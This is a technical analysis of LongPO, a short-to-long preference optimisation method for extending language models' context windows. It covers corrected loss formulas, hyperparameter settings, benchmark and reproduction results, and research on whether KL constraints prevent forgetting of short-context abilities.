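When a conversation contains several questions, Chen and colleagues combine the answers into one comparison. Their formula, as printed, adds up the *probabilities* of the answers:

$$\beta\log\frac{\sum_i\pi_\theta(y_w^i\mid x_L^i)}{\sum_i\pi_0(y_w^i\mid C_S^i)}-\beta\log\frac{\sum_i\pi_\theta(y_l^i\mid x_L^i)}{\sum_i\pi_0(y_l^i\mid C_S^i)}$$

Here $i$ numbers the questions and $C_S^i$ is the chunk for question $i$. As written, the formula would ignore most of the data. If two answers have log-probabilities of −20 and −60, the second multiplies the sum by only about $1+e^{-40}$, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The reference terms also leave out the question, and without it the model would have no reason to give the answer.

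The formula makes sense if it adds log-probabilities and includes the question in $x_S^i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MT}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_i\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^i\mid x_L^i)}{\pi_0(y_w^i\mid x_S^i)}-\beta\sum_i\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^i\mid x_L^i)}{\pi_0(y_l^i\mid x_S^i)}\right)\right]$$

This agrees with DPO's treatment of a single answer, which *GAW-PO* (2026) describes: the answer's log-likelihood is the sum over its tokens. The same rule applies to several answers in one conversation, but the notation does not specify whether the policy's score for a later answer is conditioned on the earlier questions and answers.

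The loss now sums the margins of all the questions in a conversation, so every answer gets the same push. Suppose the policy has learned three questions, with a margin of 2 each, but still gets a fourth wrong, with a margin of −5. The margins sum to 1, which gives every answer a push of 0.27. With separate losses, the fourth answer would get 0.99 and the other three 0.12 each.

Adding the margins also makes the total large. For four pairs like the lease example, it starts at −20, where the push is practically 1. The push stays above 0.99 until the policy has closed about three-quarters of the distance to the original model's gaps on the excerpts. With DPO, the push for the same conversation starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.007 by the time the policy has closed a quarter of that distance. So for most of training, LongPO with these settings raises the preferred answers and lowers the rejected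 ones at nearly full strength.

### The next-token loss

Neither original model had trained on long documents at the new RoPE base. Chen and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable, and so add an ordinary next-token loss on the long text. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MT}}-\frac{1}{|S_L|}\log\pi_\theta(S_L)$$

The sequence $S_L$ contains the whole document, the questions and the chosen answers, and $|S_L|$ is its length in tokens. The preference weight $\lambda$ sets how much the comparison counts. In the printed version, the last term is $+\pi_\theta(S_L)/|S_L|$, without the logarithm or the minus sign, and minimising that would make the training text less likely. The surrounding text calls the term a negative log-likelihood, so the version above must be the intended one.

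This term raises the probability of the chosen answers, which counters the tendency of preference losses to let the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fall. But if four answers of 100 tokens follow a document of 120,000 tokens, the answers make up about 0.3% of the sequence. Nearly all of the term is therefore continued pretraining on books, papers and code, the kind of training that caused forgetting in Dong and colleagues' experiments. The short-to-long constraint doesn't apply to this part of the loss.

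Chen and colleagues' example command gives the settings, but the formulas are in a custom trainer, so a company that reuses the trainer should check what it computes. To test the first formula, the company can give the loss function two copies of the worked example's log-probabilities, as if they belonged to two questions. If the trainer adds log-probabilities, the margin will be −10 and the loss will be 10.00. If it adds probabilities, the loss will be 5.01, because the two factors of 2 cancel. To test the second formula, the company can check that the next-token loss falls when the probability of the text rises.

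### Settings

| Setting | Paper | Released command | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 | How far a gap must move before the push fades |
| Preference weight $\lambda$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | The preference loss relative to the next-token loss |
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | The size of each update |
| RoPE base | 10 million | 10 million | How fast the position angles turn |
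| Optimizer | Adam | RMSprop | How past gradients shape each update |

With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the lease example starts at a margin of −0.5, a loss of 0.97 and a push of 0.62, against DPO's 0.50. When the policy matches the original model on the excerpt, DPO's push is 0.38 and LongPO's is 0.50. The choice of reference therefore has much less effect at 0.01, and any benefit from it should shrink too. A smaller $\beta$ also lets the policy move further, because the gap must exceed the reference's by 500 nats to reach a margin of 5, compared with 50 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1. Pan and colleagues warn that a small value can let the model degrade. But 0.01 suits conversations with four questions better in one respect, because the margins start near −2 and the pushes can respond to what the policy has learned. It is unclear which value produced the published results, so the company should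 try both in a short run.

A preference weight of 0.01 sounds negligible but isn't. The next-token loss is an average, so in a sequence of 131,072 tokens each token's log-probability has a coefficient of about 0.0000076. The preference loss adds up the tokens of an answer without averaging. At the start of the worked example, the coefficient of each token in an answer is

$$\lambda\times\beta\times\text{push}=0.01\times0.1\times0.99\approx0.001$$

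or about 130 times as much. With the command's $\beta$ of 0.01, it is only about 8 times as much. Changing $\beta$ while keeping $\lambda$ fixed therefore also shifts the balance between preference training and continued pretraining. That balance matters more than the overall size of the loss, because Adam and RMSprop both divide each gradient by a running measure of its recent size.

The learning rate is low, which by itself limits how far the model can move from the original. The DPO baseline uses the same rate, so the rate can't explain the difference between DPO and LongPO. The SFT baseline used $2\times10^{-5}$, forty times as high, which makes its drops in short-task performance hard to compare with LongPO's.

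The RoPE base of 10 million is ten times the base in the original Mistral and Qwen models. This base is large enough to avoid unfamiliar angles in a 128K window, but at 512K the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions reach angles outside their original training range.

The policy should use the new base, and the reference model should keep the old one. The reference model reads only excerpts that fit its original window, and changing its base without further training would make its answers worse. The released command has separate settings for the two models but a single setting for the base, so the company should confirm that this setting doesn't change the reference model's base. One way to check is to score a few stored answers with the reference model inside the trainer and compare the log-probabilities with those from the original model outside it.

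## Running the training and judging the reported results

Chen and colleagues trained at 128K tokens on one server with eight 80 GB A800 GPUs, using DeepSpeed-Ulysses to split each long sequence across them. Training ran at 4,401 tokens per second. The 45K samples for the Mistral model contain 3 to 6 billion tokens, so one pass takes 8 to 16 days at that speed, or up to twice as long if the trainer processes each document separately for the chosen and rejected answers. With eight samples per batch, one pass takes about 5,600 updates.

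Training is slower with longer windows. With sixteen GPUs, it ran at 4,120 tokens per second at 256K and 2,744 at 512K. The speed per GPU was less than half the 128K speed at 256K, and less than a third of it at 512K.

### Scores on long inputs

Besides RULER, Chen and colleagues used two long-context tests. Their version of InfiniteBench has three tasks on texts of more than 100K tokens: summarising, answering free-form questions about a book, and answering multiple-choice questions. In LongBench-Chat, the model answers questions about documents of 10K to 100K tokens, and a GPT-4 model scores the answers out of 10. Chen and colleagues trained the SFT and DPO baselines in the table on the same data as LongPO, but SFT used only the chosen answers. The RULER averages leave out word counting.

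| Model | InfiniteBench | RULER | LongBench-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 13.8 | 66.4 | 4.10 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 30.0 | 73.2 | 4.25 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 25.6 | 65.6 | 4.08 |
| Mistral-7B, LongPO 128K | 39.3 | 86.1 | 5.42 |
| Mistral-7B, LongPO 512K | 41.2 | 86.6 | 5.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 27.1 | 72.2 | 5.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LongPO 128K | 40.5 | 81.6 | 5.75 |

LongPO raised the Mistral model's InfiniteBench score from 13.82 to 39.27, but the gain is large partly because the original model could barely do the test. About two-thirds of the gain comes from the multiple-choice task, where the score rose from 14.4 to 67.3. Guessing among four options would give 25, so the original was probably failing to produce usable answers at this length. SFT and DPO also fixed much of that problem, scoring 53.2 and 48.1 on the same task, so LongPO's lead over them better measures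 what the method adds. That lead is clearest on the free-form questions, where LongPO scored 23.5, SFT 13.5 and DPO 10.3.

Chen and colleagues also point out that their 128K Mistral model beats GPT-4-128K, an early long-context version of GPT-4, by 39.3 to 34.8. Nearly all of that lead comes from the summaries, since the two models tied on multiple choice and were about one point apart on free-form questions.

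The Qwen model improved most at the longest lengths. Its RULER average, which this time includes word counting, rose from 24.5 to 75.4 at 128K and from 69.0 to 82.7 at 64K. At 32K, which fits in the old window, the average barely changed, but the score for following chains of variable assignments fell from 96.4 to 86.2. A company that ran only the five usual short tests would have missed this regression.

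The paper has no scores for the original models with the new RoPE base but without the additional training. Changing the base alone may account for some of the gain on long inputs, and a company can measure that effect in an afternoon.

### Scores on short inputs

| Test | Mistral, original | Mistral, 128K | Mistral, 512K | Qwen, original | Qwen, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.15 | 59.99 | 59.51 | 74.28 | 73.64 |
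| ARC-C | 59.26 | 59.34 | 60.58 | 67.15 | 65.70 |
| HellaSwag | 83.20 | 82.99 | 82.87 | 81.41 | 80.82 |
| Winogrande | 78.40 | 78.53 | 77.66 | 74.66 | 74.98 |
| MT-Bench | 6.34 | 6.35 | 6.34 | 7.30 | 7.62 |

Chen and colleagues write that LongPO "fully retains" short-context performance. On these tests, that is a fair description of the Mistral model at 128K. The Qwen model, however, lost 0.64 points on MMLU, 1.45 on ARC-C and 0.59 on HellaSwag, and gained 0.32 on Winogrande. Without the flip counts, we can't tell which of these changes are more than noise. Chen and colleagues hold other people's models to a stricter standard. They cite a 0.41-point drop on MMLU as the short-context loss that came with GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M's million-token window, but Qwen lost more than that on MMLU with LongPO.

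The SFT and DPO baselines did far worse, losing 10 to 20 points on most short tasks. Chen and colleagues show these losses in a chart, with MT-Bench rescaled to 100, but leave both baselines out of their table of short-task scores. They trained the baselines only from Mistral, so they have no matching comparison for Qwen, where LongPO lost a little.

### What the ablations can establish

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a method to see what that part does. Chen and colleagues tracked several ablation runs during training, measuring long-context ability with RULER's planted-fact tasks.

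| Run | Long inputs | Short inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (LongPO without the constraint) | Well below LongPO throughout | Fell quickly early in training |
| SFT on chosen answers | Below LongPO throughout | Fell |
| SFT on chosen answers, with the constraint | No clear verdict in the text | Level with the original model |
| LongPO without the next-token loss | Lower, and slower to improve | No result in the text |

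The SFT baseline is a poor test of the constraint, because its learning rate was $2\times10^{-5}$ and LongPO's was $5\times10^{-7}$. With Adam, a weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate in one update, so over 5,600 updates it can move about 0.003 in LongPO and 0.11 in SFT. A model that can move forty times as far can forget much more, with or without a constraint. Some of SFT's short-context loss may well come from the missing constraint, but this comparison can't show how much. It would have helped to run SFT at $5\times10^{-7}$ or LongPO at $2\times10^{-5}$.

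The DPO baseline is a much better controlled test, because Chen and colleagues gave it LongPO's settings and removed only the constraint. The resulting model did worse than LongPO's on both short and long contexts, which is the main evidence that the choice of reference matters. The result is surprising because LongPO makes stronger updates than DPO on nearly every pair.

The comparison between DPO and LongPO is hard to rely on without checking whether the DPO run kept the next-token loss. It presumably did, since the shared settings include the preference weight $\lambda$, but the paper doesn't state this explicitly. The results give some reason for doubt. DPO raised the planted-fact score only from 72.6 to 74.3, while SFT raised it to 88.7 and LongPO to 96.9. Thousands of updates of next-token training on long documents should have helped more than that, even at a low learning rate. If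 the DPO run left out the next-token loss, it differed from LongPO in two ways. The omission could also have hurt the model on short inputs, because that loss helps keep the probability of the chosen answers from falling.

SFT with the constraint could be the most useful run in the paper, but the paper doesn't report its learning rate or the form or weight of the constraint. If the run used the same high learning rate as plain SFT, the constraint alone prevented a large loss. If it used LongPO's low rate, the result has the same flaw as the comparison between LongPO and SFT.

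Chen and colleagues discuss only the long-context scores from the run without the next-token loss. Dropping that loss might have improved short-context scores, because the loss is mostly continued pretraining.

Chen and colleagues report one run of each kind, and they ran both the failed baselines and the ablations on a single seven-billion-parameter model. The work passed peer review at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but reviewers seldom retrain a model at 128K tokens. Other groups' results with the method are a more useful check.

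### Reproductions by competing teams

Three other groups have trained models with LongPO, each as a baseline for its own method. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, so a poor result for LongPO in these papers is weaker evidence than a good one. All three groups started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and none repeated the Mistral experiment.

*Training within the old window.* On the six question-answering sets from LongBench, *SoLoPO* reports 43.7 for its retrained LongPO model and 46.9 for ordinary DPO on long pairs. The gap was wider on RULER's question-answering tasks, 52.2 against 62.2. Taken at face value, this reverses the original finding that LongPO beats DPO. But the two runs differed in much more than the reference model:

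- The DPO pairs came from the long contexts and the LongPO pairs from the short ones.
- The DPO run used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, twice LongPO's default.
- LongPO's default rate was meant for batches of 8, and the *SoLoPO* team used batches of 64. With 5,000 samples that makes about 78 updates, against about 4,000 for the Qwen model that Chen and colleagues released.

The retrained LongPO model may have been undertrained. The data also didn't suit LongPO, whose reference was designed for pairs in which the original model gives the chosen answer a much higher probability. Here, both answers in each pair came from the same short context, so the original model, given that context, would assign both a fairly high probability. The long inputs averaged only 7.5K tokens, which already fit in Qwen's window. The result is a reason to try plain DPO when a model already has a large enough window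 and needs to use it better. It is much less relevant to extending the window.

The DPO model from the same experiments kept its short-context scores, averaging 49.0 over five short tests compared with 48.6 for the original model. So DPO on longer inputs doesn't always cause the collapse that Chen and colleagues saw. The collapse may occur only with inputs beyond the old window, a new RoPE base or thousands of updates, and their baseline had all three.

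*SPELL* (2025), a paper on training models by having them question and grade themselves, reports a more favourable result. For the LongPO data, the team had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write a question and answer from five documents and then answer the same question from the full set. They kept the question only if the two answers agreed, which removes cases like the lease amendment. Training on these questions raised the model's average score on four long-document tests, cut off at 16K tokens, from 38.2 to 42.8. Most of the gain came from questions over several documents.

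*SPELL* also tested the Qwen model that Chen and colleagues released, which averaged 40.1, or 1.9 points above the original. In *SoLoPO*, the same released model scored 1.5 points below the original on LongBench and 1.9 above it on RULER's question-answering tasks. All of these inputs fit in the old 32K window, so the scores also serve as an independent regression test. They suggest that the released model answers questions about medium-length documents roughly as well as before, scoring higher or lower depending on the test and the prompt.

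*Training beyond the old window.* Zhang and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiment. They followed LongPO's recipe for making data but used only 5K samples, about a sixth of what Chen and colleagues used for Qwen. They also compared short-context scores:

| Test | Original | Long SFT | LongPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.34 | 71.66 | 73.40 |
| ARC-C | 67.41 | 63.40 | 66.55 |
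| HellaSwag | 81.37 | 77.09 | 80.38 |
| Winogrande | 75.53 | 71.51 | 74.03 |
| MT-Bench | 7.70 | 7.17 | 7.73 |

On the four multiple-choice tests, LongPO lost 1.1 points on average and long SFT lost 3.7. The original paper's Qwen scores give a mean loss of 0.6 for LongPO, so the two groups roughly agree that it slightly lowers Qwen's scores. However, the table labels the model "LongPO-128K", which is part of the released model's name, so the team may have tested that model rather than training its own. The SFT loss is much smaller than the 10 to 20 points in the original paper. Mistral may be more fragile than Qwen, or the larger data set may have done more damage. The learning rate could also explain the difference, but Zhang and colleagues don't give the one they used.

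Their long-context results are less flattering to LongPO. It beat SFT on RULER overall, by 83.3 to 81.9, but only because SFT had lost ground at 32K and below. At 64K and 128K, the lengths that the training was meant to add, SFT was ahead by about two points:

| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.2 | 68.8 | 25.1 |
| Long SFT | 82.6 | 76.0 | 63.8 |
| LongPO | 86.4 | 74.2 | 61.3 |

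The released LongPO model scored 75.4 at 128K in the original paper, so more data probably helps. With a few thousand samples, a company should expect a smaller gain than the published one.

Zhang and colleagues also tried LongPO on the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, and neither run converged. They report no training curves or settings, so the cause could be the learning rate, a bug or a real limit of the method. Chen and colleagues never trained a model larger than 7B, so nobody has published a successful LongPO run above that size. A company using LongPO on a 30B model would be running an experiment and should budget for a few failed attempts.

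The case for the constraint rests on a comparison of LongPO and DPO on the same pairs, with short-context tests for both, which no group has repeated. A company could repeat it in a pilot. With 5K documents of up to 128K tokens, each run would take one to two days at the reported speed. Adding an SFT run at $5\times10^{-7}$ would also settle the question about the learning rate.

### What to watch during a run

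The two rewards are the most informative curves. For each answer, the reward is $\beta$ times the difference between the policy's log-probability on the long document and the original model's on the excerpt. Chen and colleagues plot both for their 128K Mistral run and report that the model moved towards the chosen answers and away from the rejected ones. For the lease example, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the rewards would look like this:

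| Policy's log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45, −25 (start) | −2.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| −20, −50 (matches the original on the excerpt) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −15, −95 (healthy) | 0.5 | −4.5 | 5 |
| −60, −150 (trouble) | −4 | −10 | 6 |

In a LongPO run, the chosen reward should start below the rejected one, and the two curves should cross. If both rewards start at zero, the reference model is probably getting the whole document as input, and the run is ordinary DPO.

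The margin alone is not enough to judge a run. The last row of the table has the best margin and the lowest loss, yet the correct answer about the lease is less likely than before training. If the chosen reward keeps falling while the margin grows, the model is moving probability to answers other than the chosen and rejected ones. Lowering the preference weight or the learning rate may help, and so may giving more weight to the next-token loss on the answers.

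Short-context scores need checking early, because most of the DPO baseline's short-context loss came near the start of training. A company could test after 50, 100, 200 and 400 updates, then every 500. A fixed sample of 1,000 MMLU questions is enough. If 7% of the answers change between right and wrong, the sample can reliably detect a loss of 2.3 points, and a collapse like the baseline's would be several times larger. HumanEval and IFEval are worth including because written answers tend to degrade sooner than multiple-choice ones.

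The new RoPE base lowers scores before training begins, so an early dip doesn't always mean that the run is failing. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, scores recovered within about 65 million tokens. That is roughly 60 to 125 updates with LongPO's batches, though recovery may take longer at LongPO's low learning rate. The right baseline is the original weights under the new base. It is normal for scores to start low and climb, but if they are still falling after a few hundred updates, that is a good reason to stop.

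Failure to converge is easy to miss in the total loss. The lease pair's starting loss of 5.01 adds only 0.05 to the total after multiplication by the preference weight of 0.01, while the next-token loss on ordinary prose may be around 2. The total can therefore fall even if the model learns nothing from the preference pairs, so the company should log the two losses separately. Margins that stay flat or swing back and forth for several hundred updates suggest that the preference training has stalled. A rising next-token loss suggests that the model is becoming unstable on long inputs, the problem that Chen and colleagues added that loss to prevent. With a model larger than 7B, it makes sense to check for both problems in a short run on 64K documents before paying for two weeks of training at full length.

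## Checking whether a constraint on long inputs protects short ones

The short-to-long constraint applies to answers about long documents, but the company promised its customers that answers to *short* questions would stay the same. The constraint limits the first of these quantities, and the promise concerns the second:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x_L)\,\|\,\pi_0(y\mid x_S)\big]\qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

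Here $x$ is any short prompt a customer might send. If a policy answers every question about the 110K-token lease exactly as the original model answers it from the excerpt, the first quantity is zero. The policy could still respond quite differently from the original when given the excerpt itself, or a request for a polite email.

Constraining the model on long inputs may give short ones some protection, because the same weights process both. If training leads the policy to treat the excerpt and the full lease alike, keeping its answers about the lease close to the original model's also keeps its answers about the excerpt close. But the loss doesn't require the policy to treat them alike, and this argument applies only to questions about documents. The best evidence on whether the protection extends beyond such questions comes from studies of forgetting in other kinds of training.

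### Evidence that staying close on new data preserves old abilities

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and calling software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models, some with SFT and others with GRPO, an on-policy reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. They left out GRPO's usual KL penalty and tested every model on six older benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had lost almost none of their performance on the older benchmarks, while the SFT models had lost a good deal.

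With every training method tested, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ measured on prompts from the *new* task predicted how much of its old abilities the model lost. This quantity is the divergence of the trained model from the original. If the result holds generally, a developer can protect old abilities without any data for them, and a constraint on long documents could protect short-context behaviour.

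Shenfeld and colleagues ran the most thorough test on a toy problem. They trained a small network to label pictures of clothes and, when shown a handwritten digit, to name any digit of the same parity (even or odd). They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothes. Across about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, a quadratic function of KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

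The toy problem also allowed a test of what causes the forgetting. Many sets of labels are correct, since any even digit is a right answer for a picture of an even digit. One SFT set labelled all even digits 0. Another, which the paper calls the *oracle*, used the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. Suppose the original model gives "4" a probability of 0.4, each of the other four even digits 0.1, and the odd digits 0.2 in total. The oracle drops the odd digits and keeps the proportions among the even ones, so it draws "4" half the time and each of the others an eighth of the time. SFT on the oracle's labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The damage therefore came from labels far from the original model's predictions, not from SFT itself.

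### Why this result doesn't settle the matter for LongPO

Shenfeld and colleagues put the original model first in the divergence, while LongPO puts the policy first. This difference probably matters little, since the divergence with the policy first explained 93% of the variation in the toy problem.

The difference in inputs matters more. Shenfeld and colleagues give both models the same input, which for context extension would be the whole lease. LongPO compares the policy on the lease with the original on the excerpt, so satisfying the constraint moves the policy away from the original's behaviour on the lease. In the worked example, given the whole lease, the original assigns the "no fee" answer a log-probability of −25, and a policy that satisfies the constraint assigns it −50. If the original's other answers about the lease become less likely by a similar factor, the KL, measured as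 Shenfeld and colleagues do, is about 25 nats. Ordinary DPO stops changing the policy much sooner, so its KL would be smaller. Taken literally, Shenfeld and colleagues' rule implies that LongPO forgets more than DPO, but the LongPO paper reports the opposite.

The rule may not apply to a model processing inputs far longer than its window. The models in *RL's Razor* could process their prompts properly, even when they answered incorrectly. At 128K tokens, the original model's answers are partly noise, so moving away from them may not disturb any useful behaviour. The result supports the more general idea that training does less harm when it targets answers to which the original model already assigns high probability. The original model assigns high probability to LongPO's chosen answers only when it is given the excerpt.

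On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues also tried SimPO, a preference loss on fixed pairs that is closer to LongPO. It caused about as much forgetting as SFT. However, other models had written those pairs, and the learning rates were 20 to 180 times LongPO's.

### Weaker correlations and the role of the learning rate

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026), Chen, Razin and colleagues (a different group from the LongPO team) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but KL predicted forgetting less well in their experiments. Over 18 runs, covering two small models, three tasks and three training methods, KL on the new task had a correlation of 0.52 with the average loss on other tasks. The roughly comparable figure for Shenfeld's language models is 0.84, the square root of 0.71.

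Part of that gap comes from pooling very different tasks. KL reached 1,255 on an arithmetic puzzle but never passed 62 on the other two tasks. Using the logarithm of KL raises the correlation to about 0.62, but large exceptions remain. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points after an SFT run with a KL of only 3.0, while Llama-3.2-1B lost nothing after a GRPO run with a KL of 70.6. The researchers ran two versions of SFT on each model and task, and in four of the six model-task pairs, the version with the higher KL caused less forgetting.

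Two of their other results bear directly on LongPO:

- SFT on correct answers that the initial model had written itself still caused severe forgetting, up to 34.6 points in Llama-3.2-1B. Having the model write new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of it. LongPO makes one pass over answers that all date from before training, so it can't rely on their origin to prevent forgetting.
- Removing GRPO's KL penalty on the new task's prompts made little difference to forgetting, except in the Llama models that trained on instruction-following.

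Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, question whether fresh answers matter either. They trained small models to imitate the token probabilities of larger ones, and separately varied which model wrote the answers, the order of the two models in the KL divergence, and the learning rate. The average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at $5\times10^{-5}$. Which model wrote the answers made much less difference. With the larger model first in the KL divergence, the small models learned the new task about equally well at both rates, so the higher rate brought no benefit to offset the extra forgetting.

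LongPO's rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ looks very safe beside these, but its run is much longer. As in the comparison of LongPO with SFT, the learning rate times the number of updates gives a rough limit on weight movement:

| Run | Learning rate | Updates | Rough limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piskorz and colleagues, little forgetting | $10^{-5}$ | 150 | 0.0015 |
| LongPO, Mistral at 128K | $5\times10^{-7}$ | about 5,600 | 0.0028 |
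| Piskorz and colleagues, heavy forgetting | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 150 | 0.0075 |

By this crude measure, LongPO falls between the harmless and harmful settings. The comparison is only suggestive, because Piskorz and colleagues trained models of at most 1.5 billion parameters on much shorter texts.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. A higher learning rate usually moves a model further from where it started, and Shenfeld and colleagues varied the rate in their runs, so their KL figures probably partly reflect its effect.

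### A bound that depends on the short prompts themselves

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on how much a model can forget. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be a model's average score on an old task, $B$ the difference between the best and worst possible scores, and $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens. Then

$$|\eta(\pi_0)-\eta(\pi_\theta)|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

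where $\bar D$ is the average KL per token, with the original model first. The average runs over the *old task's* prompts and over answers that the original model writes to them. The proof has three steps:

1. The average score can change by at most $B$ times the total variation between the two models' distributions over answers. Moving 5% of the probability from one answer to another, for example, can change the score by at most 5% of $B$.
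2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits total variation to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The same limit holds for the average over prompts, because the square root is a concave function.
3. The KL over a whole answer is the sum of the KLs at each token, which equals $H\bar D$.

The bound is far too loose to certify a model. When answers are scored as right or wrong, $B$ is 1, and the bound guarantees a loss of at most one percentage point only if the KL over the whole answer is at most 0.0002 nats. At 2 nats, it allows a loss of 100 points. A KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 300-token answer, but the model might still score as well as before.

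As Luo and colleagues point out, a KL penalty on the new task's prompts controls forgetting only if those prompts are sufficiently close to the old ones. Closeness can be measured by how much rarer customer prompts are in the training data than in real use. If no prompt is more than $C$ times rarer, the average KL on customer prompts is at most $C$ times the average on the training prompts. LongPO uses documents longer than 64K tokens, so ordinary short prompts never occur among its long inputs, which makes $C$ infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also requires both models to be given the same input, but LongPO's constraint compares them on different inputs, so the bound wouldn't apply even if the prompts did overlap.

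That argument leaves out the shared weights. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that includes them. For every direction in which training can move the weights, it compares how strongly the model's outputs respond on the old ability's inputs and on the penalised inputs. The largest ratio of the first response to the second is the *transfer coefficient*. For small changes, the drift on the old ability is at most this coefficient times the drift on the penalised inputs. The penalty can therefore protect inputs that have nothing in common with the ones it covers. But if training can move the weights in a direction that changes replies to vague requests without changing answers about leases, the coefficient is infinite. Such directions probably exist, because LongPO's questions ask for information from a document and few would call for a clarifying question.

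In experiments, KL penalties on the new task's prompts have protected old abilities unreliably. Luo and colleagues trained models that read images and text on five tasks in turn, then measured average accuracy across all five. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 52.15% with GRPO's KL penalty and 48.46% without it, but the 2-billion-parameter model reached 42.32% with the penalty and 44.29% without it. Kumar and colleagues trained similar models on one task with the penalty. On the benchmark where the score fell most, the model lost 7.8% of its original score in one run and 36.0% in another. They also report that text-only models forget far less under reinforcement learning, so a 36% loss is probably not typical for a chat model.

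### What a preference loss on fixed pairs leaves uncontrolled

The LongPO loss may not keep the policy's answers close to the target, even on long inputs. Like DPO, it comes from an objective with a KL term, but it never computes that term over the policy's own answers. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that a policy trained with DPO can fit its preference data almost perfectly and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

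Their proof uses three possible answers, of which the reference model only ever gives the first two. The probabilities here are invented to illustrate it:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best policy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Another policy | 0.594 | 0.396 | 0.01 |

The training pairs contain only answers 1 and 2. Both policies make answer 1 exactly 1.5 times as likely as answer 2, so they have the same DPO loss. But the second policy assigns 1% probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model, so its KL divergence from that model is infinite.

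Real models give every answer some probability, so the KL stays finite, but it can be large. If the reference gives answer 3 a log-probability of −100, the second policy's KL is about 0.96 nats, compared with 0.02 for the best policy. A policy with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 would have the same DPO loss, but its KL would be about 49 nats. RLHF avoids this problem because it measures KL on the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the KL of the best RLHF policy can't exceed $2R/\beta$.

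DPO has the same weakness even with unlimited data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) finds that the result in that case still depends on which answers the data cover. A data set fixed in advance seldom covers enough answers for a large model.

Song and colleagues, however, point out that answers share features, so probability that leaves the training pairs doesn't move to other answers at random. Suppose answer 1 has only feature A, answer 3 has only feature B, and answer 2 has half of each. All three start with a probability of one third. If the data prefer answer 2 to answer 1, a simple model can learn this only by favouring feature B, which raises the probability of answer 3 most. With a moderate shift, the probabilities of answers 1, 2 and 3 become about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so both answers in the training data have become less likely. This is a good outcome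 only if answer 3 really is the best one. The effect of long-document training on short prompts depends on the same kind of generalisation.

To test a remedy, Song and colleagues added an explicit KL penalty to DPO, measured on fresh samples from the policy, and called the method HyPO. In a summarisation task, it lowered the KL from 44.9 to 27.1 for a model of 1.4 billion parameters and from 69.0 to 49.0 for one of 2.8 billion. The summaries also won more comparisons as judged by GPT-4. In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat data:

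| Test | Original | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |
| GSM8K | 74.91 | 73.62 | 73.84 |
| MMLU | 65.68 | 65.82 | 65.74 |

The penalty seems to have preserved chat quality, though a 0.34-point difference on MT-Bench's 80 prompts is not much more than noise. It recovered little of the small loss in mathematics. So DPO's uncontrolled KL is measurable, but it did only modest harm in this experiment.

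LongPO's next-token loss counters some of this drift, but only on long inputs.

### Measuring whether the protection reaches short prompts

The company can measure how far the constraint's protection extends in its own training run. For each saved copy of the model, it estimates three KL divergences on a few hundred prompts. Each divergence takes the original model as its first argument and uses answers that model generated beforehand, as in the procedure for estimating KL on short prompts.

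| Input to the original model | Input to the new model | What the KL reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt and question | Whole document and question | Whether the long answers have come close to the target |
| Excerpt and question | The same excerpt and question | Whether protection reaches short questions about documents |
| Ordinary short request | The same request | Whether it reaches everything else |

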